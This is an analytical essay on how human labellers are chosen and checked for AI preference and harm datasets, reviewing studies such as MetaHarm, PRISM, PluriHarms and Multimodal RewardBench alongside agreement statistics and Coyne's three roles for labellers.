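Kumar and colleagues recruited crowdworkers only for Lend an Ear. They took the crowd scores for the other three collections from earlier studies, which had hired people in different ways. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) hired all their crowdworkers under a single rule. Crowdworkers, trained experts and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo labelled 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless and sorted the harmful ones into six categories.

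The 544 MTurk workers held the Masters qualification that Anthropic had used and had approval rates above 95%. Before the task, 93.89% of them passed five filter questions, so the questions can't have done much to separate good labellers from bad ones. Agreement among the three workers who labelled each video was low, with an alpha of 0.21.

Pay and time may explain some of this. Workers got $2 for 25 videos and took a median of 18.37 minutes, which is about $6.50 an hour and 44 seconds per video. They had instructions to skim videos longer than five minutes, but 44 seconds is short even for skimming.

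The experts were ten students of communication and digital media who trained extensively and then labelled for four months. On whether a video was harmful or harmless, they agreed at 0.88 by Holsti's index, a measure of raw agreement. Comparing this directly with the crowd's alpha of 0.21 exaggerates the gap, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and Holsti's index doesn't. The experts called about 82% of the videos they could classify harmful, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.82² + 0.18² = 70% of them. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.6, which is still much better than the crowd. The students agreed less on some categories, with raw agreement of 87% on addictive content but only 59% on hate and harassment.

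Jo and Wojcieszak then treated the experts' labels as correct and scored the other two groups against them using the area under a ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.70 and the crowdworkers 0.52. For a yes-or-no label, the score is the average of the share of harmful videos identified as harmful and the share of harmless videos identified as harmless. The crowdworkers were therefore only 4 percentage points more likely to call a video harmful if the experts had called it harmful than if the experts had called it harmless. For GPT-4-Turbo the difference was 40 points.

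This is worse than an alpha of 0.21 would suggest. If the workers had shared the experts' idea of harm and made independent mistakes, a majority vote of three would have matched the experts far better than chance. Perhaps they had a different idea of harm. The project's categories covered gameplay videos, celebrity gossip and exaggerated titles, which few people would call harmful without instruction. The experts used the clickbait label most often, while the crowd most often chose misinformation. Some of the 0.21 may also come from workers agreeing that a video had been taken down, which was one of the possible answers.

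MetaHarm gives good evidence that people who have studied a project's rules for months apply them more consistently than people who are new to them. It offers little evidence about domain expertise, because there was no comparison group with the same training but a different degree, and nobody checked the students' labels against actual harm to viewers.

### Specialists, doctoral students and a clearer rule

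The political texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* come closer to separating subject knowledge from careful reading. The researchers took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text discusses fiscal policy, and drew 100 texts from each. Three doctoral students in political science, who were also the paper's authors, labelled every text without conferring. Thirteen language models also labelled every text, and 165 crowdworkers labelled 20 each.

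| | Seven tasks with higher agreement | Seven tasks with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students, all but the weakest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did on both sets of tasks. They disagreed most on the texts that divided the students and the models. On the harder tasks, the students agreed with each other too little to count as reliable judges by the usual conventions for alpha. On one of these tasks, judging whether a text used emotive rhetoric, they agreed on 53% of texts, no more than expected by chance.

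The students had training in political science but were not specialists in the 14 subjects, so the researchers asked five specialist scholars to label some of the texts on climate security and fiscal policy. They found no systematic evidence that the students disagreed with the specialists more than with one another. On these texts, specialist knowledge gave no obvious advantage over careful reading and some general training. However, the check covered two tasks and the students disagreed considerably among themselves, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

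Rewriting the instructions made a larger difference. One of the weakest tasks was judging whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. For this task, the researchers added clearer definitions, explicit cases to include or exclude, and guidance on mixed texts. Alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

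The students had already seen the texts and had developed the new rule themselves, so some of the rise may come from familiarity. BeaverTails also raised agreement by splitting the task into two stages, apparently without changing staff. These results favour spending a week on the instructions before hiring better-qualified people.

A clear rule can make labels reliable but less valid. If emotive rhetoric were defined as any text that contains a word from a fixed list, everybody would agree on the labels, but the list would miss a good deal of emotive writing. The same researchers warn against forcing every unclear text into a category, since this raises agreement but can distort what the labels are supposed to measure.

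### Preference labels from workers of mixed expertise

None of these studies collected preference labels. Miranda and colleagues did so for MultiPref, a dataset they built to study when to use human feedback and when to use a model's. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 different prompts, and four people of differing expertise labelled each comparison. The labellers also recorded whether each preference was clear or slight, and rated the answers' helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately.

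*ResponseRank* uses these data to train reward models that learn how strong a preference is as well as its direction. A standard reward model treats every comparison alike. *ResponseRank* sorts comparisons by a sign of how strong the preference is, and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues tried three such signs and tested each reward model on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

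| Sign of a strong preference | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| All or most of the four labellers agreed | 3.0 points better than the standard method |
| The labeller called the preference clear | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| The labeller answered quickly | Poor |

With agreement as the signal, the reward model matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons, so agreement among people of mixed backgrounds provided information that labellers' own reports mostly did not. Response time probably failed because MultiPref's workers also had to fill in ratings and reasons, so the total time would not show how long the choice itself took.

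The experiment doesn't show whether the more expert workers gave better labels, because every method combined the four labels and none trained a reward model on the experts' labels alone. A direct test would train one reward model on each group's labels, using the same pairs and the same number of labels, and compare them on a benchmark whose answers came from neither group. The 30% saving also leaves out the cost of collecting several labels per pair, which is necessary to measure agreement. A project that usually collects one label per comparison would have to pay for more labels before it could save any.

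### Professionals at $250 an hour

Some current projects no longer use crowdworkers for difficult material. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a set of 5,211 comparisons for testing judges of AI systems that answer questions about images. Part of the test required college-level knowledge of 30 subjects. The Meta researchers recruited experts in each subject and in mathematics through the data company Surge AI, at $250 an hour. Three people judged each item.

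Even these labellers agreed only modestly at first. In early trials, all three gave the same verdict on an answer's correctness 61% of the time. The researchers then revised the instructions over several rounds, and unanimous verdicts rose to 75%. The new instructions told labellers to concentrate on major errors and to count omissions as errors. Labellers would now fail an answer that described a picture only as "a photo of a person", but they would no longer fail one over whether the liquid on a garage floor was oil or water, which the picture didn't settle.

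Unanimity among three is a stricter measure than agreement between two. When three people answer yes or no and are not unanimous, exactly one of the three possible pairs agrees. The pairwise rate is therefore

0.61 + 0.39 / 3 = 0.74 before, and 0.75 + 0.25 / 3 = 0.83 after

If about half the answers were correct, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.48 and 0.67. The well-paid experts initially reached about the same level of agreement as OpenAI's researchers had on summaries in 2020, and their agreement improved when they were told what counted as an error.

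The strongest evidence that the experts were worth hiring comes from a different part of the project. For knowledge and mathematics questions, the researchers first selected model answers that ended with the right result, then asked experts to read the reasoning. The experts rejected about 40% of these answers because the reasoning was flawed. A labeller who checks only the final result against a key would accept all of them, and so would train or test models to reward flawed reasoning that reaches the right result. Yasunaga and colleagues did not give the same answers to non-experts, so it is unknown how many of these flaws a careful person without a degree would have found.

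For training data, a labeller's price matters as much as their skill. At $250 an hour, one expert costs as much as 38 of MetaHarm's crowdworkers. Under the earlier rule that a label is worth the square of the labeller's skill above guessing, a label from an expert who is right 95% of the time is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and one from a crowdworker who is right 75% of the time is worth 0.5² = 0.25. If both take equally long, the expert's label is worth about three of the crowdworker's but costs 38 times as much. The expert becomes better value when the material is so hard that crowdworkers are right only 57% of the time, because a crowdworker's label is then worth 0.14² = 0.02 and the expert's is worth about 40 of them. The expert is also better value when crowdworkers share a mistake.

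Yasunaga and colleagues were building a test, where each label has to be right, so paying for experts made more sense. They left out comparisons on which the three labellers all chose differently or most saw no difference. This gives the test clearer answers but removes many of the cases on which professionals disagree.

### Experts who disagree with each other and with themselves

The removed cases may be common in subjective work. In the 2022 MTurk experiments, three researchers in the field agreed with one another less than the selected workers did. In *JudgmentBench*, the most senior lawyers diverged furthest from the intended ranking of legal answers. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Nine experts scored business proposals language models had generated from patents, rating technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, customer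 need, market size and competitive advantage. Three had a background in language technology research and six worked in the IT industry, with 6.4 years' experience on average.

About three months later, the researchers asked the experts to score some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Changes this small fit ordinary wavering about a scale better than a change of mind. The paper does not give the number of proposals, but the percentages exactly match three, three and two scores out of eight, so the sample may have been very small.

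Lin and colleagues also tried to get Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce each expert's scores. Without any examples, it matched one expert's scores 33.8% of the time and another's 2.3% of the time. Training on a few of an expert's own scores usually helped, but accuracy across the nine experts still ranged from 21.5% to 45.9%. These differences suggest that the experts used the scale differently, though the paper gives no direct measure of agreement between them.

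They then gave the model each expert's written account of how they assigned scores. For seven of the nine experts, this made the match worse than supplying only the expert's background. The experts may rely on judgement that they can't fully put into words. The researchers suggest that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising. Or an 8-billion-parameter model may not be good at using such criteria, since the smaller models in the political-text study also did worse with more detailed rules.

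How well the model matched the experts also depended on the question. Across the experts, its accuracy averaged 36.4% on technical validity, which a reader can judge largely from the proposal, and 4.1% on innovativeness, which requires knowing what already exists. As in the empathy study, judgements that went beyond the text were the least predictable. Projects are also most likely to want experts for these judgements, so the value of expertise is hardest to verify where it should matter most.

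### Language models as the comparison judge

A model that agrees with experts on one task as well as they agree with one another may still be a poor substitute for experts or crowdworkers on another. On Multimodal RewardBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best judges tested, picked the answer the experts had found correct or better 63% of the time on general correctness, 68% on general preference, 69% on mathematics and 74% on specialist knowledge. These were models from late 2024, and the questions involved images. But Gemini's success with empathy a few months later would not have shown a developer how well a model could check a caption against a photograph.

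Models can also agree with experts for the wrong reasons. In the empathy study, the three models agreed with one another slightly more than the three experts did (median alpha 0.60 versus 0.55). High agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, since they train on much the same text. In MetaHarm, GPT-4-Turbo reached an alpha of 0.78 across three runs on the same videos, which measures only the model's consistency with itself.

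Detailed scoring rules raise a similar difficulty, because people and models can agree on how to apply rules that reward the wrong behaviour. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used language models to score how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. The scoring model starts each answer at 10 points and makes deductions from a fixed list, such as 7 points for giving the complete solution to a student who asked for guidance. Four models scored the answers, and 468 people scored some of them as a check. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer assistants that score lower, such as experienced users who would rather have an immediate answer than a clarifying question.

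Agreeing with the crowd's average score is an even easier target. If two workers' scores correlate at *r*, a single worker's scores correlate with the average of a large group at √*r*. With *r* = 0.2, a typical worker reaches 0.45, and a model can beat that by learning the group's general tendency, as Anthropic's reward model probably did. With experts whose scores correlate at 0.6, a typical expert reaches 0.77. So a model may agree with the crowd's average better than individual crowdworkers do, while being no better a judge than the crowd. If the crowd mistakes a brush-off for sympathy, the model will repeat the error more consistently than the workers did.

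## Filtering labellers by their own consistency

When Lin and colleagues' experts scored some of the business proposals again three months later, they changed most of their scores. A project can check any labeller this way without an answer key or a second labeller. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make such checks before combining labels, because people who contradict themselves may have had no preference to record. The researchers also estimate how verdicts about harm change when a project drops its less consistent labellers.

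### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question, asked months apart, correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to be answering almost at random. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. The distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know", but most labelling tasks don't offer it.

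A constructed preference is a preference that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments from 1971 onwards, people chose one option over another, then rated the rejected option higher when asked to give each a number. People also choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate. Such answers still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A.

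A measurement artefact comes from the labelling process, for example when a labeller misreads the task or the scale. A genuine preference stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, fits the person's related views, and predicts what they do.

Only some of these problems call for removing labellers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, but redesigning the question when preferences are constructed. For artefacts, they suggest repairing the task or screening the labellers.

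### Repeated items in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their ideas on two public datasets, neither designed for repeat testing. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, many on controversial subjects, and scored the answers. Participants sometimes typed the same message twice and got the same reply from the same model, so the dataset contains some accidental repeats.

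The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs (19.9%). The prompt was identical in 135 of these pairs, but the response was also identical in only 65. So in more than half of these apparent inconsistencies, the labeller had given different scores to different responses, as labellers should.

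The paper also reports that the median PRISM labeller was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. More than 26,000 of them have identical prompts, which is over three for every conversation in the dataset, so most of these are probably different answers to a single message.

Requiring the same prompt, response and model left 44 pairs, which the researchers sorted by hand.

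| Category | Pairs | Average gap in score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

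These 44 pairs are real contradictions, but they don't show how common contradictions are, because the researchers selected pairs scored at least 15 points apart and don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores. The categories also follow largely from the coding rules. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange and decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classed all 18 pairs of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

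A labeller who scores "Hello" inconsistently might still judge medical answers well, so dismissing them for that would be odd. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves advise removing generic exchanges from preference data.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has prompts but no model answers. For it, 100 people in the United States, recruited on Prolific, rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent.

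| Equivalent pair | Average ratings of the two versions | Labellers whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The first asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues regard these as the same dangerous request. Someone without an engineering background could think the first sounds worse, and many people apparently did, since the average ratings differ by 15 points.

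The other four pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating, such as how graphic a description of cruelty the prompt asks for. Labellers clearly rated these pairs in the wrong order only 7.9% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues nevertheless include all seven pairs in their headline figure for PluriHarms, which counts 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%) as inconsistent because they differ by at least 15 points. According to the paper's appendix, in 106 of those the labeller rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. The stricter count of 78 contradictions (11.6%) is more informative.

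### The inconsistency ratio

To find out what happens when a project removes inconsistent labellers, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different score, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded items. They had three language models assign the PluriHarms prompts to 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a labeller had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

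inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme / variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all that labeller's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the labeller's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a ratio well below 1 as evidence of stable ones. They averaged each person's ratios and split the labellers at the median, so the "high-inconsistency" labellers are the upper half. Most labellers averaged below 1, and the inconsistent ones did not form a separate cluster.

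The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Across labellers, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers then drew five labellers at a time from the whole group or from either half, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. The more consistent half's verdicts differed from the whole group's on 17 prompts, and the less consistent half's differed on 11.

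The paper concludes that filtering out high-inconsistency labellers flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures overstate the filter's effect. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, and the average for everyone lies about midway between them, so dropping one half moves it by about 6.6 points. The paper doesn't show how it reached 18.6%, but 17 + 11 = 28 prompts is 18.7% of 150, so the figure probably adds the two comparisons. The filter changed 17 verdicts, or 11.3%. Most of these presumably went from harmless to harmful, since the remaining labellers were stricter.

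Dropping half the labellers at random would also change some verdicts. If the share of people rating a prompt above 50 were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, a random half of 100 labellers would reverse the majority on about 4% of prompts, or six of the 150. PluriHarms concentrates on borderline prompts, so a random half could reverse more than six. Seventeen changed verdicts are probably more than chance would produce, but the paper reports no comparison with random halves.

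### Strict labellers and consistent ones

Careful labellers can look inconsistent by this ratio, because Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to contain different degrees of harm. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand prompts, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and then selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. A labeller who notices these differences should give varied ratings within a theme, while one who rates every prompt about self-harm at 100 gets a ratio of 0 for that theme.

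The ratio also depends on a labeller's threshold. Suppose 100 prompts are ranked from 1 (mildest) to 100 (worst), and two labellers each rate every prompt above their threshold 100 and the rest 0. The strict labeller's threshold is 20 and the lenient labeller's is 80. Both apply their rule with perfect consistency, and their ratings have the same overall variance. On a theme with ten prompts, ranked 55, 60, 65 and so on up to 100, the strict labeller rates all ten 100, so the ratio is 0. The lenient labeller rates four of them 100 and six 0, so the ratio is about 1.65.

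The result would be reversed in a theme of mild prompts. Whether this explains the correlation of −0.65 therefore depends on the mix of themes, which Ghafouri and colleagues don't examine. They take the correlation to show that unstable labellers are more permissive. It could equally mean that the ratio classifies labellers as unstable because they are permissive, in which case the filter removes one side of a disagreement about harm.

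Li and colleagues provide some evidence that these labellers held stable views. They gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it had seen the group's average ratings instead. Some of that improvement may come from learning how strict each person is. But if most ratings were non-attitudes, a person's earlier answers would have helped much less.

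Inconsistency, measured by the ratio, also varies more between topics than between labellers. In a statistical model of 2,216 ratios from 97 labellers, differences between topics accounted for about half of the unexplained variance and differences between labellers for about 11%. Age, education, income, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a project couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent candidates in advance. It might gain more by rewriting the questions on the topics with the most inconsistency than by replacing labellers.

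### What would show that the new verdicts are better

If filtering labellers changes the verdict, the choice of labellers matters, but the change doesn't show which group was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

Specialists could help to settle this. Reactor engineers could judge the reactor prompts and clinicians the prompts about self-harm, without knowing how either group of labellers had voted. They would only need to judge the 17 prompts where the filter changed the verdict, because the majority was the same on the rest. If the filtered group's judgement were no better than the full group's, specialists should agree with each about half the time. They would have to agree with the filtered group on at least 13 of the 17 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A larger test would be to train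 one reward model on each group's labels and see which better predicts specialists' verdicts on new prompts.

Even a repeat test with identical items would not reveal whether labellers interpret the criteria as the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user asks what to say to a bereaved friend. A labeller who equates helpfulness with information might choose an explanation of the stages of grief over a short, kind message, and choose it again a month later, passing the test even if the developer meant something else by "helpful". The researchers acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for validity. To detect such differences, they suggest interviewing labellers about how they understand the criteria and testing whether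 particular items work differently for different groups.

Good judgement may not strictly require consistency. If two answers are about equally good, an excellent judge may pick either one on different days. A low consistency score, like low agreement between labellers, can come from hard items.

Shared habits can also make labellers consistent without making them accurate. Someone who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent each time, gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, which is also the rate at which two such labellers agree. Someone who always clicks on the longer answer gives the same answer twice 100% of the time, whatever their accuracy.

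For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller. They estimate that 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, a self-agreement rate of 68% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to raise suspicion about someone who guesses, and so repeats their answer half the time, but not to rank reasonably careful labellers.

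### Inferring care from ordinary use

Repeat tests require control over what labellers see. A chatbot user asks their own questions and normally never sees the same pair of answers twice. Cai and Li get round this by showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. The method then has four steps:

1. The developer estimates μ, the share of questions on which people would prefer the stronger model's answer. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could do this with a few tens of labelled examples.
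2. The developer counts how often each user picks the stronger model. By the earlier formula, a user with attentiveness η should do so with probability ½ + η(μ − ½).
3. An algorithm that works in rounds, as MACE does, estimates how attentiveness is distributed among all users and uses this to refine the estimate for each person.
4. The developer ranks users by estimated attentiveness and trains only on the labels of those near the top.

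Suppose μ is 0.8 and two users each make 50 choices. One picks the stronger model 38 times (76%), so η = (0.76 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.87. The other picks it 29 times (58%), so η = 0.27. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, which is why the algorithm also uses information from the other users. If μ were only 0.6, the standard error would be more than three times as large.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 users with about 50 choices each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, and trained a model on their labels. In eight combinations of model, prompts and user mix, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by between 1 and 8 percentage points, and by about 4 on average. The benefit depended on the difference between the two models that wrote the answers:

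| Models that wrote the answers | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, after filtering | Win rate, filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

In the last row, both answers come from the same model, so the choices contain no information about attentiveness and the filter does nothing.

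The true attentiveness is known because the users were simulated. When a simulated user paid attention, a reward model called Skywork made the choice, and when they didn't, the choice was random. Skywork also supplied the estimates of μ and scored the trained models. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people behave as the formula assumes and if Skywork's preferences are the right ones. Scores on two tests that didn't depend on Skywork, of general knowledge and school mathematics, changed by at most three points, and not always upwards. The gains aren't evidence about real chatbot users.

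The repeat test and the two-model test would catch different people, as a few imaginary labellers show. (The table assumes that the developer shuffles the order of the models.)

| Labeller | Repeat test | Stronger model against weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails | Fails |
| Always clicks the first answer | Passes, unless the order changes | Fails |
| Always clicks the longer answer | Passes | Passes if the stronger model writes longer answers |
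| Takes "helpful" to mean "informative" | Passes | Passes if the stronger model is more informative |
| Reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style | Passes | Fails |

The two-model test uses outside information, the known ranking of the models, so it can catch a person who is consistently wrong. It also treats unusual taste as carelessness. Cai and Li partly allow for this by letting μ differ between groups of users, such as doctoral students in different subjects, but the developer has to know the groups beforehand. A user who likes short, plain answers would still look inattentive if everyone else in the group preferred the stronger model's longer ones.

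## Genuine disagreement and whose judgement sets the standard

A test like Cai and Li's penalises unusual taste. How much this matters depends on how often labellers disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* examined this in two datasets where several people judged every pair of answers.

In MultiPref, labellers compared about 10,000 pairs of answers and either marked their preference as clear or slight, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between a person's two scores as that person's preference. They called a pair divided if labellers preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeller clearly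 preferred the first answer and at least one clearly preferred the second. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read 100 pairs with divided labels from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then sorted 50 more such pairs from each dataset by cause, and a pair could have several causes.

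| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request could mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusing because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
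| | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | One or both answers contain mistakes or nonsense | 14% | 24% |

A request can be unclear, as when a user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings.

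The paper reports that factors such as technical level, length or an unclear request influenced over 75% of disagreements. Those three causes add up to at most 68% in MultiPref, so the "over 75%" figure presumably also includes format and taste. The samples were small, so any single percentage could be off by about ten points.

The list has no category for a labeller who clicked carelessly. "Errors" means mistakes in the answers, which some labellers missed or minded less than others. The researchers also inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the labellers. Someone who preferred the longer answer may have wanted the detail, or may have mistaken length for quality, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seem to have done. One round of labels also can't distinguish a firm minority taste from the lack of a stable preference. Still, Yeh and colleagues, whose annotators explained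 their choices, attributed only 2% of disagreements to labelling mistakes.

### Divided verdicts in reward models

When labellers are split between two answers, a Bradley-Terry model can represent this by giving the answers nearly equal scores. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models do so. It measured the chance that a strongly divided pair has a smaller gap between its scores than another pair, so guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on the majority's labels from MultiPref got 0.458. Training on every individual label didn't help (0.438), and two larger public reward models got 0.494 and 0.400. The models tended to give strongly divided pairs gaps at least as wide as those of other pairs. One likely reason is that the features that divide people, such as length and format, also have a large effect on the scores.

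Single-number scores also can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. A perfect single-number model predicts 50% both when everyone finds two answers equally good and when half of people love one answer and half love the other. The researchers therefore trained models that predict an average score and a spread for each answer. They treated a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, 68% of people call a tie and almost nobody has a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% call a tie, and 23% significantly prefer each answer.

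These models predicted individual labels about as accurately as the ordinary kind (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref). They were better at finding the divided pairs, but their score of 0.615 is still far from reliable. The one language model tested as a judge had the same difficulty, naming a winner in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed.

### What an agreement filter removes

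Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that labellers are poor, and a filter on agreement can remove people whose judgement is sound. Imagine a large pool in which 70% of people like detailed answers and 30% like short ones. Length decides everyone's choice on 40% of pairs, and on the rest any two people agree 85% of the time. Someone who likes detail agrees with the average colleague on

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 79% of pairs,

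and someone who likes short answers on

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 63%.

A cutoff of 75% removes all the labellers who like short answers and no others. Agreement between two labellers rises from 74% to 91%, but the developer loses the view of nearly a third of its users. Screening by agreement with researchers would have the same effect if the researchers like detailed answers.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wanted from its labellers. If it wanted its own taste reproduced, the filter worked.

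### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can play. In the extension role, they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide, and the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, as a vote does, even if the developer believes they are wrong.

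Coyne argues that labellers get this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to accept their decision.

| Role | Whom to select | Apt check | What agreement between labellers means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | The developer's gold labels | They have learned the same standard |
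| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement, and outside facts where they exist | They may have found the right answer |
| Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A separate survey of the community | The community is of one mind |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Whether the selection was fair and the developer kept to the result | The panel is of one mind, which it need not be |

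For the last two rows, Coyne says only that developers should avoid gold labels and agreement scores, so the checks shown there are inferred from each role's purpose. He also says that a majority verdict suits extension and factual questions, where disagreement is mostly noise. For community standards, he says developers should keep the percentages, since the split is what they are trying to measure.

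### One answer and three judges

Suppose a user asks how to do a five-day water fast. The assistant gives a day-by-day plan and advises stopping if the user feels faint. Is the answer harmful?

A member of the developer's policy team says yes, because the company's guidelines rule out plans for extreme dieting. A clinician also says yes, because going without food can dangerously lower blood sugar in people who take insulin, and the plan never mentions this. A clear warning might change the clinician's verdict but would not change the policy team's. A representative panel of 100 members of the public votes 60 to 40 that adults can decide this for themselves and that the assistant should answer.

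The three verdicts don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions: whether the plan breaks the developer's rules, whether it endangers people's health, and whether an assistant should be allowed to provide it. A labeller who clicks "harmless" has made a mistake in the extension role, missed a medical risk in the evidence role, and cast a vote on the panel. Because the panel splits 60 to 40, its members would agree with each other about as often as if they had guessed, even if all 100 had thought hard about the question.

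The wording of the question can make the labeller's role clear. Coyne's examples include asking which output best fits company policy, whether an output is true given what the labeller knows, whether most people would find it offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it. If the question is only "Is this harmful?", labellers have to choose a role themselves.

### Matching the criteria to the roles

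Agreement with researchers is the right criterion when labellers are meant to extend the researchers' own judgement. The InstructGPT and Llama 2 tests scored candidates largely on this agreement, which makes sense if the aim was to find people who could stand in for the staff. When labellers are meant to provide factual evidence, the same test can do harm, because it rejects a clinician who knows that the researchers' answer is wrong.

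Expertise is the right criterion for choosing labellers when the questions are factual and within the expert's field, but experts have no special standing to decide whether an adult may go on a risky diet. Representativeness is essential for authority and is the obvious choice for measuring community standards, though a representative sample has no advantage in checking a drug dose.

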